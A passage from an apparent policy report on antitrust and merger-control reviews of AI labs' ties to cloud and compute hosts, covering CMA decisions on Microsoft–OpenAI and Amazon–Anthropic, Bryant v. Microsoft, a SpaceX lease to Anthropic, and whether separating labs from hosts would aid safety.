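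The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) leaves open whether Amazon had material influence, because Anthropic's UK sales were below £70 million and the two companies' combined share was too small on every measure the CMA tried. Size would hardly be an obstacle today, since the current threshold of £100 million is only about 0.4 percent of Anthropic's worldwide revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Since 2025 the CMA has also had a "hybrid" test, which covers deals between a company active in Britain and a large company with a high enough share of any British market. Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026) gives the threshold as 33 percent, which Google easily meets in internet search.

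### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The four-month limit largely decided the OpenAI case. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), officials had not thought the 2019 investment worth investigating because OpenAI then sold nothing in Britain. By the time ChatGPT made the partnership important, it was too late to review that influence, and the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

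The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its investigation into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, less than three weeks after OpenAI agreed to take Sam Altman back as chief executive. It concluded that Microsoft had influenced his return but had not driven it, since OpenAI's own executives and staff had organised the petition to reinstate him. But it wrote that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. The CMA had read internal documents from both companies, so its findings are better evidence of Microsoft's role than the public statements made at the time.

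The decision is also the best official evidence that compute gives a host leverage. The CMA found that controlling OpenAI's compute gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure" on the company. OpenAI first told officials that Microsoft had no material influence, but in September 2024 it described potential levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs, which the published decision does not name. OpenAI may have had a motive to stress its dependence by then, because it wanted more freedom to use other suppliers.

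Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity in January 2025, six weeks before the CMA's decision. The CMA relied on this change when it concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but not control. The investigation may have encouraged Microsoft to loosen the terms, though OpenAI's growing need for chips could also explain the change.

Microsoft did cross the threshold for merger review when it hired almost all of Inflection's staff in March 2024 and licensed its technology. The CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* that a team and its know-how can amount to a business even without other assets. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's product, which put Microsoft and Inflection's combined share of British visits to chatbot websites above 25 percent. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few users and put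 little pressure on competitors.

By the same reasoning, the CMA could probably have reviewed Microsoft's hiring of OpenAI's staff if they had accepted its offer in November 2023. A review would have done little to help OpenAI's board, because the board gave way within days and the CMA's Inflection decision took more than five months.

### Google's stake and the British cloud market

In August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The Justice Department then asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and Microsoft an advantage. The department dropped the request in March, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

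Judge Mehta's September 2025 decision let Google keep its Anthropic shares. It barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google's Gemini app, because Mehta wanted to stop Google from repeating in AI what it had done in search. The case was about Google's power over search, so the court did not have to decide whether Google influenced Anthropic.

The CMA could investigate the cloud market without a merger because the investigation covered a whole industry. In its final decision, in July 2025, it found that competition was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of British customers' cloud spending, and technical barriers and fees for moving data out made it hard to switch providers. The decision recommended that the CMA consider using its newer powers over large digital companies against Amazon and Microsoft.

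The investigation's provisional report from January 2025 found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had strong positions in renting out AI chips. According to the OpenAI decision, the report also found that access to leading models was not yet a strong reason for customers to choose a particular cloud. That may have changed, because the three clouds now handle nearly half of Anthropic's sales.

### Inquiries still open in December 2026

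The open inquiries mostly concern chip companies. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, lists these:

- The FTC is reportedly investigating whether the chip designer Arm uses its control of essential processor designs against companies with which it now competes.
- The US Justice Department is asking how Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face might tie developers to Nvidia's chips.
- European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open to other companies' hardware.

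The Commission can normally review a merger only if at least two of the companies each have EU sales above €250 million, and Hugging Face has annual revenue of $150 million. Bologa reports that an EU court is due to rule in December on whether the Commission was entitled to review Nvidia's purchase of another small company, Run:ai. A ruling against the Commission would make small AI companies harder to protect. Such a ruling would matter less for Anthropic, where the main obstacle is having to show control.

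No authority is publicly known to be reviewing SpaceX's lease to Anthropic.

### Bryant v. Microsoft

Private plaintiffs can challenge a compute contract that regulators have not challenged. In October 2025, eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in federal court in Northern California (*Bryant v. Microsoft Corporation*, 2025). They allege that Microsoft used its exclusive contract to restrict OpenAI's supply of compute while preparing its own chatbot, Copilot. They argue that the shortage of chips led OpenAI to charge more, answer more slowly and hold back new features.

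The plaintiffs' main evidence is that the price OpenAI charged software developers fell, they say, by as much as 80 percent immediately after Microsoft let OpenAI buy compute from Google in June 2025. They call this a natural experiment. They also allege that OpenAI's prices were 136 to 200 times those of competitors during a price war that February.

Neither comparison is strong. OpenAI attributed its June price cut to more efficient software, and the February figures compare different models, some of which cost much more to run. The subscription price is also a problem for the plaintiffs. One paid $20 a month for ChatGPT in February 2023, and several still paid $20 when they sued, four months after the restriction eased, so they have to show that they received a worse product for the same price.

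The subscribers want damages and an order against future restrictions. Their case has some support from the CMA, which found that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models but redacted what Microsoft had done. No ruling on the merits has been reported.

The plaintiffs count delayed models and features as an injury. If they are right, Microsoft slowed a competitor's releases for commercial reasons. A court would measure the harm to customers and would have no reason to ask whether OpenAI used the extra time for safety tests.

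### The British test applied to SpaceX and Anthropic

The factors from the Mistral and Google decisions can be applied to SpaceX's lease.

| Factor | What is known | Does it suggest influence? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and board seats | SpaceX has reported none in Anthropic | No | Any right to be consulted |
| Share of compute | Almost half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026; the lease's maximum price equals about 13 percent of Anthropic's total commitments | In the short term | SpaceX's share of the working chips through 2029 |
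| Exclusivity | Anthropic also rents from Google, Amazon and Microsoft | No | Limits on moving work elsewhere |
| Power to withdraw | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | Yes | Any faster right to take chips back |
| Consent to Anthropic's plans | Musk claims a right to reclaim computers over harm to humanity | Only if the contract contains it | The contract itself |
| Conduct in practice | The companies enlarged the lease in 2026 | Unclear | Internal documents |
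| Size in Britain | Worldwide revenue of about $33 billion in nine months | Not relevant to influence | UK sales in the last full financial year |
| Time limit | The larger lease became public on 26 October 2026 | Not relevant to influence | The date of the amendments |

The CMA would probably not find that SpaceX has material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic has three other large hosts. But the argument for material influence is stronger here than it was for Microsoft and Mistral. British guidance gives the example of a lender that could threaten to withdraw its loans unless the borrower follows a certain policy. A host could similarly threaten to withdraw a large part of a lab's chips, although SpaceX would put a third of its own revenue at risk by doing so.

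A clause requiring SpaceX's consent to a model release, or messages showing that Anthropic had altered its plans to keep SpaceX satisfied, could change the answer. The CMA can demand such documents. If the larger lease counts as a new deal, the CMA would have until about late February 2027 to act.

The British government plans to narrow the list of factors that the CMA may consider. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* expects the change to make little practical difference.

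### What a clearance says about safety

No authority decided in these reviews whether a lab makes its own safety decisions. Under merger law, authorities assess whether a deal will raise prices, reduce choice or keep out new competitors, and "policy" in the British test means commercial policy. In four of the five British cases, the CMA stopped before deciding whether the deal harmed competition. It wrote in the OpenAI decision that its lack of jurisdiction did not mean it had found that the partnership raised no concerns.

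The CMA's decision records OpenAI's statement that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. The CMA accepted that OpenAI often acted independently, but made no separate finding about safety work. The decision therefore does not prove that OpenAI makes safety decisions independently.

The Google decision is more reassuring, because officials searched internal documents for signs of deference and found none. If Google had regularly pressed Anthropic to release models early, they would probably have found some trace of it. But the search ended in 2024, before Anthropic committed to pay Google $121.3 billion.

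Even if an authority found a serious safety problem, merger law would give it little power to address it, because any remedy has to repair the harm to competition. A remedy might require a host to keep supplying a rival lab, for example, which would protect the lab's independence but could also make it harder to cut off a dangerous model.

### Whether separating the companies would help

Some critics want authorities to intervene more. Bologa quotes Gail Slater, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who worries that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI through "preferential access to compute". One safety argument for intervention is that a lab with no ties to its rivals could delay a model without fearing that it would lose access to chips. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports the opposing argument, because in it more competitors shrink the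 front runner's lead and leave less room for caution.

How much force each argument has depends on which tie an authority cuts:

- **Google sells its Anthropic shares.** The number of labs stays the same. Google loses a weak financial reason for restraint, and Anthropic gains little independence, because the shares carry no votes.
- **Google's cloud business becomes a separate company from its AI lab.** The number of labs again stays the same. The cloud company no longer has a model of its own to favour, though it still earns more when every lab trains more.
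- **Labs may not rent computers to each other.** Anthropic loses much of its capacity, and SpaceX may use the chips to train Grok. This could turn a landlord back into a serious competitor.

The racing argument is therefore strongest against a ban on leases and weak against the other two. Its strength also depends on how many labs are already competing. In the race model, adding a third lab reduces the average lead from a third to a quarter of the range of capabilities, while adding a sixth reduces it only from a sixth to a seventh.

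Cutting ties could also leave fewer labs, since Anthropic and OpenAI relied on money and chips from much larger companies to grow. Fewer labs might race less, but those left would probably be the companies that own the data centres, and they have no outside host to check them.

Separating cloud businesses from labs would increase the labs' independence the most and affect racing between them the least, but it would take years of litigation. Judge Mehta's refusal to break up Google in the search case also suggests that courts would be reluctant to order it. Longer notice periods and barriers around cloud customers' data would bring some of the benefit much sooner. An authority could ask for both as conditions of a deal if it could show that the deal harmed competition.
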